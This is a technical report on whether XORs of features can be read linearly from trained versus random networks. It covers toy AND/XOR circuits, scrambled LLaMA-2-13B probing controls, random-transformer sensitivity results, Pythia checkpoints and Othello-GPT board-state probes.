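Hänni and colleagues introduced the task of computing every pairwise AND with few neurons. Jake Mendel, a co-author, described a frozen-layer comparison in a forum discussion of the paper. He and his colleagues trained networks with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, once on all 4,950 ANDs and once on the XORs. They then repeated this with the first layer frozen at random standard normal weights and zero biases, training only the readout. For both functions, the errors were comparably small whether the first layer was trained or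 frozen.

Mendel called this evidence weak because the team did not yet know how small an error should count as success. All but the largest errors in his results were below 1/4, the floor for AND, but that is not a demanding standard. The floor for XOR is 1/2, so small errors on XOR are better evidence that the layer contributes something.

AND is also a weak test because a network could classify every AND correctly even if its ReLU layer did nothing useful. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses threshold units that read pairwise ANDs directly from features stored along random directions, with no ReLU layer in between. When the number of active features k is small relative to the total m, this requires between about 2k log m and 16k log m dimensions, depending on the unit's cutoff and on how one counts errors. No threshold unit of this kind can compute XOR from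 two features whose effects add.

Mendel also estimated that for a fixed number of active inputs, the average error of a random layer with d neurons falls as 1/√d, and the largest error as log d/√d. He guessed that the constant in the first estimate was less than 10. With 100 neurons, a constant of 10 would allow an average error of 1, so the estimate is too loose to be useful at the size he tested. The sign-agreement readout behind Theorem 3 would have a typical error of about 0.41 at this size, even with only two active inputs (scaled from the earlier table). Mendel expected trained readouts to do better than such formulas in any given finite layer.

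A trained layer cannot beat the 1/√d rate by much on average. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower bound for linear readouts of F directions packed into d dimensions. If each readout outputs 1 for its own direction, the mean square of its outputs for the other directions is at least

(F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

Suppose exactly two of Mendel's 100 inputs are active. There are then 4,950 possible activation vectors, one for each AND, and the readout's constant adds a dimension, so d is 101. If every output that should be 1 is exactly 1, the outputs that should be 0 have a root-mean-square error of at least 0.098. This figure is this report's own calculation from the bound. The limit is the same for trained and random layers.

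Borobia and colleagues also measured seven random codes, each with independent entries, and all came within 0.05 per cent of the bound. A random ReLU layer's outputs are not fully independent, but its weights do not favour any pair, so it should also come fairly close. If it does, training could reduce the average error only slightly, although it could still reduce the largest errors.

### Two weights per neuron

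Newgas, an independent researcher, studied what a trained layer learns on the AND task, which Mendel's comment did not describe. His standard network had 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, of which exactly 3 were active at a time, so 3 of the 4,950 ANDs were true for any input. Because almost all outputs should be 0, he weighted the loss so that pairs with neither, one or both inputs active counted equally. He also used weight decay, which penalises large weights.

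After training, nearly all of a neuron's input weights took one of two values, typically 0.1 with probability 0.75 and −0.25 otherwise, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which. These weights average to nearly zero, which presumably helps by keeping the neuron's total input near the point where ReLU bends and inputs can interact.

For any two inputs a and b, the neurons then fall into four classes. The table uses a bias of 0.05 and ignores the other inputs, as Newgas does. The last column is the interaction term, calculated for this report.

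| Class | Weights on a, b | Share of neurons | Neither | Only a | Only b | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B1 | 0.1, −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| B2 | −0.25, 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.10 |
| C | −0.25, −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Class A, the largest, has no interaction because its neurons stay on and add their inputs. The other three classes provide the nonlinearity. A readout of 4 × (A + C − B1 − B2) gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND.

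### Any truth table from the same neurons

The readout for XOR can be solved one column at a time. When both inputs are active, only class A is on and XOR should be 0, so A gets a weight of 0. When only a is active, A and B1 both output 0.15 and XOR should be 1, so B1 gets a weight of 1/0.15, or 20/3. B2 gets the same weight by symmetry. When neither input is active, all four classes output 0.05 and XOR should be 0, so the weights must add up to zero and C's weight is −40/3.

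The same steps work for all 16 truth tables of two inputs. Each weight below is the total for a class, which the readout divides among that class's neurons. The OR row is this report's own calculation, and the row for *a* corrects the paper's printed formula, which swaps B1 and B2.

| Output | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 8/3 | −4 | −8/3 |
| a AND b | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 |
| a OR b | 4 | 8/3 | 8/3 | −28/3 |
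| a ⊕ b | 0 | 20/3 | 20/3 | −40/3 |

Newgas trained the network only on ANDs, yet the XORs can be read out without changing the ReLU layer. The method requires only that the four classes' truth tables be linearly independent, which holds for many choices of weights. The method extends to three inputs, with eight classes of neurons, but the error grows quickly with the number of inputs.

Newgas estimates that noise from the other active inputs causes a readout error with variance proportional to s²/d, where s is the number of active inputs and d is the number of neurons. This agrees with the rate derived earlier for a random layer.

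This method doesn't depend on training either. Mendel reported a similar argument by his co-author Kaarel Hänni for normally distributed weights, which sorts the neurons by the signs of their weights on a and b. Four adjustable coefficients can then satisfy the four conditions of a truth table. Without background inputs, neurons with two positive weights output 0.80 on average when one input is active and 1.60 when both are. Neurons with mixed signs average 0.80 when only the input with the positive weight is active, 0 when only the other is, and 0.33 when both are. Neurons with two negative weights always output 0. Total weights of −0.89 on the first group and 2.14 on each of the two mixed groups then give XOR on average (numbers calculated here).

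### Freezing the layer

Newgas repeated his training with the first layer frozen at random values. The readout weights formed a similar pattern, shown for a layer of 10,000 neurons with uniformly distributed weights. The trained layer had a lower loss, but only by a constant factor, which he plots but doesn't state as a number. He therefore suggests his results could also mean that any Boolean function can be read linearly, with some error, from sparse features stored in sufficiently random directions.

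Even with 4,950 neurons, enough for each AND to have its own, training still produced the dense circuit. Newgas attributes this partly to weight decay, which favours spreading a computation over many small weights. He also argues that the dense circuit has a lower error than the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues when s grows more slowly than √d/log² m, where m is the number of inputs and d the number of neurons. In the sparse construction, each neuron connects to each input with probability log² m/√d. But with 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the threshold for s is about 1.5 (calculated here), below his value of s = 3, and each neuron in the sparse construction would connect to about two thirds of the inputs. The comparison applies to very large networks and can't explain why training produced the dense circuit in this one.

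The dense circuit also has limits. With 10 or more of the 100 inputs active, training began to produce degenerate solutions, especially in networks with no more neurons than inputs. In some runs the first layer's weights stayed at their initial values and only the readout learned, so ordinary training in effect produced a frozen random layer.

In other runs, the output for each pair was roughly 0.4(a + b), with no interaction. The value 0.4 is the least-squares slope for AND when the three cases are weighted equally and there is no constant (calculated here), so the ReLU layer contributed nothing that a linear layer couldn't. XOR can't be read from an additive circuit like this, so training that produces one could make XORs less readable than random weights would.

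### Which direction a probe would find

Marks's worry about probes trained only where b is false applies to these circuits too. Newgas's answer was that regularisation should favour a, because the XOR readout needs larger weights. The class totals in the table understate that difference, because the XOR's heaviest weight falls on class C, which has the fewest neurons to share it. Counted neuron by neuron, the squared weights for XOR add up to 12.5 times those for a. In the random layer with normal weights, where the four groups are equally large, the ratio is about 8. (Both ratios were calculated here, with equal weights within each group.)

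A real probe isn't limited to these two readouts. Suppose a probe is fitted to the learned circuit without background noise, with b fixed at 0. It uses the smallest sum of squared weights that gives 0 when a is false and 1 when a is true, with no penalty on the constant. When b becomes 1, a pure readout of a would still give 0 and 1, while a pure XOR readout would give 1 and 0. By this report's own calculation, the fitted probe gives 0.48 and 1.35. It still ranks the two cases correctly and has learned almost nothing of the XOR, but b shifts both outputs upwards, leaving the output for false a just below the cutoff of 0.5.

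In a footnote, Newgas adds that penalising absolute rather than squared weights may reverse the preference for some proportions of the two weight values, but he doesn't give those proportions. With his representative values, the absolute weights add up to 80/3 for the XOR and 40/3 for a, so the basic feature still has the advantage. He maintains that regularisation would favour one of the two directions in either case. That would prevent an even mixture of them, but a probe that relied on the XOR would fail completely when b changed.

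### Random codes in the 2026 toy models

More recent toy-model studies compare trained weights with random ones, though not for AND or XOR. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs, minimising the mean fourth power of the error. After training, each input had large positive weights on five to seven neurons and small negative weights on the rest.

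They then replaced this pattern with random ones in which each input had large weights on five neurons. They fitted only the two weight values and the scale of a readout computed from the weights. The loss was 1.90 times that of the trained network, or 1.36 times after they rearranged the pattern to reduce overlaps. Because the loss is the fourth power of the error, a loss 1.90 times as high means errors only about 17 per cent larger (calculated here). The choice of neurons for each input therefore matters little, as long as the weights have the right general form.

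The same paper reports that a "random network" has about 56 times the loss of the trained one. A network that handles half the inputs perfectly and ignores the rest has about 28 times the trained loss, so one that always outputs zero would have about 56 times, about the same as the random network. This baseline is no substitute for a frozen layer with a properly fitted readout, and a researcher who reported only the factor of 56 would greatly overstate what training had added.

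The choice of loss can reverse the comparison. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks and measured how much a linear readout of one feature picks up from the others. Training with the fourth-power loss brought this cross-talk to within 0.02 per cent of the theoretical minimum, where random codes already are. Training with squared error left it 19 to 32 times higher. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's results suggest a reason. When they used squared error, their network learned half the features perfectly and ignored the rest. The fourth-power networks did beat an untrained code on another measure, the largest number of active features for which linear recovery is possible in the worst case. Their advantage narrowed from 1.42 to 1.18 as the width grew to 400.

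### Differences from a language model

Mendel and Newgas both trained the readout on every pair. When the first layer is also trained, the loss rewards it for making all the ANDs readable. A language model has no evident reason to compute "Alice" AND "not", so the frozen version is closer to Marks's case. The gap between the two versions measures how much a layer improves when the task rewards these interactions, but not how next-word prediction training affects interactions it doesn't directly reward, which it might strengthen, leave unchanged or remove. Newgas has suggested informally, without testing it, that a network with two unrelated sets of ANDs to compute would spread both over all its neurons, so that XORs across the two sets would also be readable.

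Results for pairs of inputs also don't carry over to functions of many inputs. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, studies functions that are true when at least one of m ANDs is true, where each AND has its own block of m² inputs. He proves that a ReLU network trained by a gradient method can learn them in time roughly exponential in m^(2/3), whereas the number of fixed features needed to make all of them linearly readable grows exponentially in m. No such gap is possible for pairwise XORs of n inputs, because the inputs and their n(n − 1)/2 pairwise products are always enough to make every XOR linearly readable.

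The inputs in the toy experiments are also sparse and nearly independent. When exactly 3 of 100 are active, knowing that one input is active lowers another's chance of being active only from 3 per cent to 2 per cent. The other inputs act like random noise, which the readout can average away. Features of real text tend to occur together, so their interference may not cancel in the same way, and many more may be active at once. Newgas's circuit started to break down at 10 active inputs in 100, and Roger's random networks did not make XORs readable when the inputs were dense and independent.

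## Scrambled and freshly initialised language models

Marks also tested whether XORs arise by chance in a whole language model. A deep network alternates linear maps with nonlinear steps many times, and he thought that almost any such process might leave some direction along which a probe can read a ⊕ b. If so, a probe should still find the XOR after the model has lost everything it learned. He therefore permuted the weights in each matrix and vector of LLaMA-2-13B along the last dimension, ran the city sentences through this scrambled copy, and trained new probes.

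Probes could still read has_alice and has_not. Marks had expected this, because a token has the same vector every time it appears, even if that vector is random. The probe for has_alice ⊕ has_not did not beat 75 per cent, which an OR-type probe can reach without any XOR information. Probes could no longer read label, the truth of the statement. He found that unsurprising too, because the scrambled weights no longer link cities to countries and he had chosen the sentences so that single words don't reveal whether a statement is true.

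Only one of the three pairwise XORs is informative here, because the scrambled network has lost label. Both has_alice ⊕ label and has_not ⊕ label depend on facts the network no longer contains, so their probes would fail however thoroughly it mixed its inputs. The evidence against the chance explanation comes from has_alice ⊕ has_not, on one model and one layer, and apparently with a single scramble. The drop from near-perfect accuracy to 75 per cent or less is much too large to be sampling error, but it doesn't show that the interaction term is zero, since logistic regression can miss a weak one.

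### The rerun on generated text

Some of the scrambled network's scores were far below 50 per cent, so Marks repeated the experiment with more data. He used 10,000 inputs, each a random text followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed". The random text ended with either LLaMA-13B's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. The features were has_true, has_banana and label, which here records whether the text ended with the most likely token. Marks posted the accuracies for both networks as charts, without giving the numbers.

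He remarked that the has_true probe had done surprisingly badly, apparently on the scrambled network. In hindsight this seemed reasonable to him, because "true" or "false" was the second-to-last token and he had read the activations at the last token. But this weak result makes the rerun a poor test of XOR, since a failed XOR probe may only reflect the loss of has_true. For example, if the best probe for has_true is right 60 per cent of the time, the floor for has_true ⊕ has_banana is at most 55 per cent.

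Marks thought a more thorough study would need features that a linear probe can clearly read and that don't depend on single tokens. A fully scrambled network can hardly provide these, because the features that remain after scrambling are those that can be inferred from a token's identity. This control can therefore test XORs only of word-level features, not of features that depend on meaning.

### Three networks without learned structure

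Marks considered drawing new weights from some distribution, but thought permuting the trained weights was slightly more principled. He argued that permutation erases what the model learned while keeping many basic statistical properties of the weights. A third option is to use a step-0 checkpoint, a copy of the model that its developers saved before the first training update. Meta released only trained weights for LLaMA-2, so this option requires another model, such as one of the Pythia models.

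| | Scrambled | Freshly initialised | Step-0 checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight values | Trained values, including outliers | New draws from a starting distribution | The model's own starting values |
| Scale of each layer | As after training | Chosen by the researcher | Chosen by the developers |
| Token identity | One fixed vector per token | One fixed vector per token | One fixed vector per token |
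| Attention pattern | Unlearned, with trained scale | Unlearned, with starting scale | Unlearned, with starting scale |
| Normalisation gains | Trained values on the wrong dimensions | Usually all 1 | Usually all 1 |
| Independent copies | As many as needed | As many as needed | One per training run |

The scale of the weights matters because it affects how nonlinear a network is. LLaMA's MLPs use a smooth function that is almost linear for small inputs, so a network with small weights has only weak interactions between features. If training enlarges the weights, a freshly initialised network may have weaker interactions than a random network of the trained scale, and comparing it with the trained network would overstate the effect of training. Permuting the trained weights avoids this error because it keeps their scale. Drawing normal weights with the same standard deviation as each trained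 matrix would also keep the scale, but would remove the outliers.

Marks's description of the permutation fits two procedures. He may have shuffled the entries of each row of a matrix separately, which destroys nearly all relations between rows. Or he may have reordered the entries of every row in the same way, which preserves the distances between token vectors, so the names of countries remain close to one another if training put them there. Each matrix also keeps its singular values, which describe how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. This second procedure disconnects the layers from one another but preserves some of the structure within them. "Alice" and "not" each still have a fixed vector under either procedure, but anyone repeating the control should specify which one they used.

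### How attention may weaken the interaction

A single random layer can make an XOR readable when few other features vary, and Marks's short, uniform sentences seem to meet that condition. The scrambled model may still have failed to make the XOR readable because "Alice" and "not" are at different positions, and attention has to bring information about both to the same position before the model can combine them. Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis.

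"Alice: The city of Kaifeng is not in Mexico." has about 14 tokens. Suppose that every attention head in the scrambled network spreads its weight evenly over all T tokens. Changing "Alice" to "Bob" then changes the activation at the full stop by an amount proportional to 1/T. For an interaction, the two words must also meet in a nonlinear step. If they meet at the full stop, each arrives with a strength of 1/T, and a smooth nonlinearity responds to small inputs with a joint term proportional to their product, 1/T². They can also meet at the position of "not", where "not" has its full strength. But "Alice" reaches that position with a strength of 1/T, and the result loses another factor of T on its way to the full stop. Either way, the interaction is weaker than the separate effects by a further factor of T. (This scaling argument is made here.)

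*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the separate effects of individual bits in transformers that read N bits followed by an end marker. If layer normalisation includes the usual small positive constant that prevents division by zero, flipping one bit changes the activation at the end marker by at most a fixed multiple of 1/N. The paper gives no corresponding bound for interactions between bits.

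The bound holds for both trained and random weights, as long as they stay within a fixed range, so it can't by itself explain why the two networks differ. However, the multiple can be enormous, because the estimate behind it grows exponentially with the size of the query and key matrices, which determine where each head attends. In a 14-token sentence, a trained head can put most of its weight on "Alice", with little dilution.

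The hypothesis also depends on the scrambled network's attention being nearly even, which in turn depends on the network's width and the scale of its weights. With random query and key weights of standard deviation σ and normalised inputs of width d, the attention scores have a standard deviation of about σ²d (calculated here). For σ = 0.02 and d = 1,024, this is 0.41, so a token whose score is one standard deviation above average gets only 1.5 times the typical weight. At LLaMA-2-13B's width of 5,120, the same σ gives 2.05, and such a token gets nearly eight times the typical weight. One token can then take about half of a head's attention in a short sentence. In one of their experiments with narrower networks, Zhong and Andreas (2024, *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*) had to multiply the query and key weights by 10 to make the attention patterns vary more.

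Attention spread evenly over the tokens automatically produces one interaction between speaker and negation, but the probe can't use it. Adding "not" lengthens the sentence by a token, so the share of "Alice" in the average falls from 1/13 to 1/14. The speaker's effect is therefore slightly weaker in negated sentences but has the same direction. The four combinations of speaker and negation still form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross, so no flat boundary separates the XOR.

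Each further layer counteracts dilution by adding routes through which the two words can interact. By layer 14, these routes might make up for much of the loss in a 14-token sentence. The generated texts should also have been more favourable, because Marks read the activations at "banana" or "shed", where that word has its full strength. If attention is spread evenly, the interaction there shrinks no faster than the effect of "true" itself. If probes had read has_true well, dilution would therefore have been no reason to expect the XOR probe to fail.

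A direct test would measure the length of the interaction vector r relative to that of the speaker's separate effect p, at the full stop in the scrambled network, while adding more and more fixed text to every sentence and recording the attention weights. If dilution is responsible, the ratio should fall roughly as 1/T. If the ratio stays the same, or the attention is far from even, the dilution explanation is probably wrong.

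### What random transformers compute

Researchers have studied the outputs of random transformers more thoroughly than their hidden states. Much of this work measures sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the network's output if flipped on their own. On every input, a function that copies one bit has a sensitivity of 1, the XOR of two bits has 2, and the parity of all N bits has N.

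In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) sampled between 75 and 1,000 random networks per configuration and fed most of them 20-bit strings. When they drew the weights uniformly from −10 to 10, or from a normal distribution with standard deviation 10, transformers were much more likely than LSTMs, an older recurrent design, to have very low average sensitivity. With the smaller weights common in practice, both had low sensitivity, though that of transformers was somewhat lower. The scale of the weights can therefore change what a random network computes, which supports Marks's decision to preserve it.

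Kövér and colleagues looked at how sensitivity varies from string to string, as well as at its average. They tested 500 random transformers under each of four initialisation schemes, with two to six layers, on strings of 100 bits. In the vast majority of strings, few or none of the bits changed the answer when flipped individually.

The XOR of two particular bits has an average sensitivity of only 2 on 100-bit strings, compared with 50 for a Boolean function picked at random, so its sensitivity is no reason to conclude that random transformers can't represent it. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that highly sensitive transformers occupy only a small volume of parameter space. But the functions they show to be fragile depend heavily on products of about as many bits as the input contains, whereas has_alice ⊕ has_not involves two words however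 long the sentence is.

The main theorem of Kövér and colleagues does apply to the XOR of two bits. For a transformer with D dimensions and L layers and random weights, it guarantees at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity zero once N is large enough. The XOR of two bits has no such strings, so a random transformer almost surely fails to compute it on sufficiently long inputs. But a function that copies a single bit has none either, and the same theorem rules it out. In Marks's experiment, the scrambled network lost the XOR but kept has_alice, and a theorem that excludes both can't account for that difference.

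The theorem is also asymptotic, as Kövér and colleagues emphasise. For LLaMA-2-13B, with 5,120 dimensions and 40 layers, the exponent is about 59. The guaranteed number of strings would exceed the total number of strings, 2^N, until N reaches 535 (calculated here), so the theorem does not apply to a sentence of 14 tokens.

Another difference is that these studies examine a network's output, while a probe is trained to find its own readout. Suppose the activation at the full stop consists of a large constant part plus, when the speaker is Alice, a perpendicular shift a tenth as long. A random readout direction with no added constant gives different answers for Alice and Bob only about 3 per cent of the time (calculated here), so nearly all random outputs would be the same for both speakers. Without other variation, a trained probe would still classify the speaker perfectly. A network's output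 can therefore be insensitive to a feature that a probe can decode from the hidden states, and the same would be true of a faint XOR.

Zhong and Andreas came closer to a probing experiment. They froze the middle layers of random transformers and trained only the embeddings (which turn tokens and positions into vectors), the output layer, or both. One of their tasks was addition modulo 199, which, like XOR (addition modulo 2), depends on combining two inputs. The table gives median accuracies over ten restarts of a two-layer network of width 1,024. The modular addition figures are for pairs of numbers not in the training data.

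| Trained parts | Modular addition | Finding a marked item | Decimal addition | Balanced parentheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 0.4% | 17.7% | 27.3% | 92.3% |
| All embeddings, no output layer | 1.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Token embeddings and output layer | 100% | 98.5% | 48.5% | 100% |
| All embeddings and output layer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training only the output layer is the closest equivalent of a linear probe. On modular addition, a frozen random network trained this way reached 47.9 per cent accuracy on its training pairs but did no better than chance on new ones. When the token embeddings were also trained, the same kind of network solved the task perfectly. Random layers can therefore compute the necessary interactions between inputs if the inputs are suitably embedded.

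Zhong and Andreas attribute this success to low-dimensional subspaces in which the random layers already perform the task. In the modular addition network with frozen middle layers, ten directions accounted for 72.9 per cent of the variance in the embeddings, compared with 42.0 per cent in a fully trained network. This fits the theory of random layers, in which mixing works best when few independent features vary.

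An XOR probe might still succeed where training the output layer alone fails on modular addition, because the probe sees all four combinations of a and b during training, while the modular addition readout has to handle pairs it has never seen. Marks scrambled LLaMA's embeddings as well as its layers. Keeping the trained embeddings and scrambling only the layers could have tested whether the learned form of the inputs matters. But those embeddings were not trained with the scrambled layers, so they might help much less than the ones Zhong and Andreas trained.

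### Is a random network the right comparison?

One commenter on Marks's experiment argued that a random network is a poor way to refute the idea that XORs are incidental. In the commenter's view, training favours representations that can serve many prediction tasks with few further nonlinear steps, ideally none. Many Boolean combinations of features would then be linearly readable, including some the model has no use for. There is no reason to expect random weights to produce such a general-purpose representation, so their failure is not evidence against this explanation.

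The commenter is right about that explanation, but Marks designed the control to test a different one. He asked whether the architecture, token identities and general statistics of the weights are enough to make an XOR readable by chance. For has_alice ⊕ has_not in LLaMA-2-13B, they apparently are not. He acknowledged in the same write-up that the control does not rule out that the XOR is a by-product of useful computation, because a scrambled network does no useful computation. The commenter accepted that the XOR might be incidental and objected only to the words "by chance", so the two positions are compatible.

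The commenter also predicted that XOR probes would get worse in layers before the 14th because the model has had less time to build a general representation. Such a decline wouldn't be strong evidence by itself, because an XOR probe will fail under any explanation if attention has not yet brought "Alice" and "not" to the full stop. The useful layers are those where probes already read both basic features well but the XOR poorly.

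The control also can't rule out that training matters only for bringing the signals together. Trained attention might carry strong signals for "Alice" and "not" to the full stop, where an MLP with almost any weights would mix them. Scrambling the whole model destroys both steps at once, so it can't show which one the XOR depended on.

A partial scramble could test whether an XOR becomes readable through learned computation or through mixing that random weights also produce. The researcher would find a layer of the trained model where probes can read a and b but not their XOR, keep the model intact up to that point, and scramble the MLPs that follow. If probes can still read the XOR in later layers, the mixing doesn't have to be learned. If they can read it only with the trained MLPs, learned computation is the better explanation. This would also work for features such as label, which a full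 scramble destroys. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on XORs.

### What a fair comparison must match

The two networks should represent the basic features about equally well. Equal probe accuracy doesn't establish this, because a probe may score 100 per cent on has_alice in both networks while the speaker's effect is far stronger in one. It would be better to report the lengths of p, q and r in each network, relative to the other variation in the activations. If a or b is harder to read in the scrambled network, that network's XOR floor is also lower, so it is fairer to compare each network's excess over its own floor.

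Token position also matters. The full stop is a natural place to probe a trained model, which may have learned to gather information about the sentence there, but it has no special role in a scrambled model. Random mixing might be more likely to produce a detectable XOR at the position of "not", where one of the two words is represented at full strength. Marks also carried over the choice of layer 14 from his work on trained models. A researcher who tries several layers and positions should try the same number for both networks and choose the best one using data separate from the final test set.

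Using the same probe settings on both networks can still favour one of them. If the scrambled network's activations are a tenth as large as the trained network's, a probe needs weights ten times as large for the same margin, which makes a penalty on squared weights a hundred times as large. The probe may then fail to detect a faint XOR that it would have used at the larger scale. Rescaling the activations to the same overall size and tuning the penalty separately for each network would avoid this problem.

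A scrambled network is only one of a very large number of possible scrambles. If the XOR is not decodable from a single scrambled network, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of scrambles that would make it decodable is still 95 per cent. Ten such failures in a row lower the limit to 26 per cent, and 59 lower it to just below 5 per cent (calculated here). Networks as wide as LLaMA-2-13B probably behave much alike from one scramble to the next, so a few repetitions may be enough in practice, but Marks's experiment did not measure that variation.

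## What training adds: checkpoints, useful XORs and rival explanations

Scrambling LLaMA-2-13B made has_alice ⊕ has_not unreadable, so training seems to have contributed something to the XOR, but the scrambled network can't show what. Probing a model at successive points in its training can help answer that, as can studying an XOR that a network plainly needs. Both kinds of evidence come from small models, and the first has been published only in a single forum comment.

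### Pythia-70m during training

EleutherAI, a research group, saved copies of its Pythia language models at many points in training so that others could study how models learn. Pythia-70m, one of the smallest, has six layers and 512 activations per token. In the discussion of Marks's experiment, Clément Dumas asked Hoagy Cunningham, who had proposed one of the explanations below, whether XORs should be decodable in a model this small. Cunningham expected accuracy somewhat above 50 per cent. Dumas replied that his team had exceeded the 75 per cent floor only at the last layer and at step 16,000.

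Dumas was then a master's student at ENS Paris-Saclay, and his CV lists a project on the emergence of XOR features that began in January 2024. In his comment, he links to a video but doesn't name the features or dataset, or give the test-set size or accuracies. The project's code is *geometry of truth*, the modified copy of Marks's repository, so he may have used Marks's features or similar ones, but that is a guess.

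Step 16,000 is about 11 per cent of the way through Pythia's 143,000 training steps. If the XOR became decodable there and stayed decodable, training produced it fairly early. If it was decodable only at that checkpoint, the score may be noise. Suppose Dumas probed six layers at 20 checkpoints, with 600 test sentences, and every probe's true accuracy was exactly at the floor. The best of the 120 scores would then average about 79.5 per cent if the scores were independent (calculated here). A second random seed, or the accuracy at each of the four corners, would help to distinguish a real effect from noise.

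The comment doesn't list the checkpoints, so it also doesn't show that XORs were unreadable at step 0. A weak result in a six-layer model doesn't conflict with a strong one in a model nearly 200 times its size. No later study seems to have tracked XORs, or any other Boolean combinations of unrelated features, as a language model trains.

### An XOR with a use

In the board game Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, with no board as input. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with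 93.29 per cent before training.

Both players follow the same rules for legal moves, which depend on whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. Let a be true when a disc is black and b be true when black is to move. The disc belongs to the opponent when exactly one of these is true, so "theirs" is a ⊕ b and "mine" is its negation. Unlike has_alice ⊕ has_not, this XOR has an obvious use in determining which moves are legal.

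Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, and linear probes did poorly at every layer. Two-layer MLP probes did far better than linear ones on the trained network, but hardly better on a randomly initialised one. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels to mine, yours and empty, and found that linear probes could recover the board state. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) measured the accuracy of such probes layer by layer, and they worked even in an Othello-GPT with one layer. The table gives the percentage of squares classified wrongly, and its last row is converted from those accuracies.

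| Labels and probe | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty, linear | Random | 26.7 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Black/white/empty, linear | Trained | 21.9 | 20.6 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Black/white/empty, MLP | Random | 25.5 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| Black/white/empty, MLP | Trained | 11.3 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Mine/yours/empty, linear | Trained | 9.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

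*From States to Dynamics* (2026) later confirmed the linear result with a linear probe that classified 99.4 per cent of squares correctly at layer 5 (counting from 0) over 1,000 held-out games. The network also uses the representation, since Nanda and his co-authors could control its moves by adding and subtracting vectors along the probe's directions.

The random network's error of 25 to 26 per cent is limited evidence about XORs, because a rule that knows only which squares are filled would do slightly better. About 53 per cent of squares are empty on average. If the rule guesses the colour of the other 47 per cent by coin flip, it gets half of them wrong, for an error of 23.5 per cent (calculated here). The probes on the random network therefore seem to have recovered roughly which squares were filled and almost nothing about colour. Working out the colour means tracking every flip since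 the start of the game, and random weights don't do this.

A random network that has lost a disc's colour can't show whether random mixing would have combined colour with the turn. The scrambled LLaMA had the same problem with has_alice ⊕ label, because it no longer contained label. Comparison with a random baseline shows that Othello-GPT learned to track the board, which is a much harder computation than one XOR.

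### The XOR that Othello-GPT lacks

The failed linear probes for black and white bear more directly on RAX. Each of the features "black disc", "black to move" and "their disc" is the XOR of the other two. In Othello-GPT, ownership is the feature with a clean linear representation, so colour is the derived one, the XOR of ownership and the turn. Human players would probably treat colour as basic and ownership as derived.

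RAX therefore predicts that a linear probe can also read colour, provided it can read the turn. The turn should be easy to read, because it depends almost entirely on whether the number of moves so far is odd or even, and the network receives each move's position in the sequence. Yet Li and colleagues' linear probes never got more than 79.6 per cent of squares right. A probe that read ownership, the turn and the empty squares perfectly, and simply added their effects, could get three quarters of the colours right, or about 88 per cent of all squares (calculated here). The actual scores are lower even than this, as can happen when training minimises a probabilistic loss.

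*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the same kinds of probe with a different floor, the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. On the released Othello-GPT, the linear probe for colour was right on 74.5 per cent of squares. Its excess over this floor was −0.30, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe for "mine" and "theirs". The paper concludes that disc placement alone explains the colour probe's accuracy.

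Othello-GPT thus looks like a counterexample to RAX in a trained transformer. This argument is original to this report and assumes that the turn is linearly decodable at the layers in question. It doesn't contradict Marks's results, which concern a far larger model and ordinary sentences, but training can make one XOR easy to read while leaving a closely related one hard.

The number of features may be part of the reason. Othello has 125 of them: whether each of the 60 initially empty squares is filled, whether the disc on each of the 64 squares is mine or theirs, and whose turn it is. If these features were independent, balanced and perfectly readable from 512 activations, a linear probe could explain at most 5 per cent of the variance of their pairwise XORs on average. The network had room for only some of these XORs. The 5 per cent figure comes from the limit for dense features derived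 earlier, and is only a rough guide because Othello's features are neither independent nor balanced.

### Mixing and interference

Marks rejected the simplest explanation for his result, chance mixing, after the scrambled-network test. But the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a probe can predict a property that the trained network never uses, because even random networks make many functions of their inputs linearly readable.

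In Cunningham's explanation, the XOR is also an accident, but it depends on training. He suggested that the network computes feature a slightly differently when feature b is present, because the same attention heads and neurons serve both features, and that it doesn't compute the XOR separately. A probe can find the difference as long as it is systematic.

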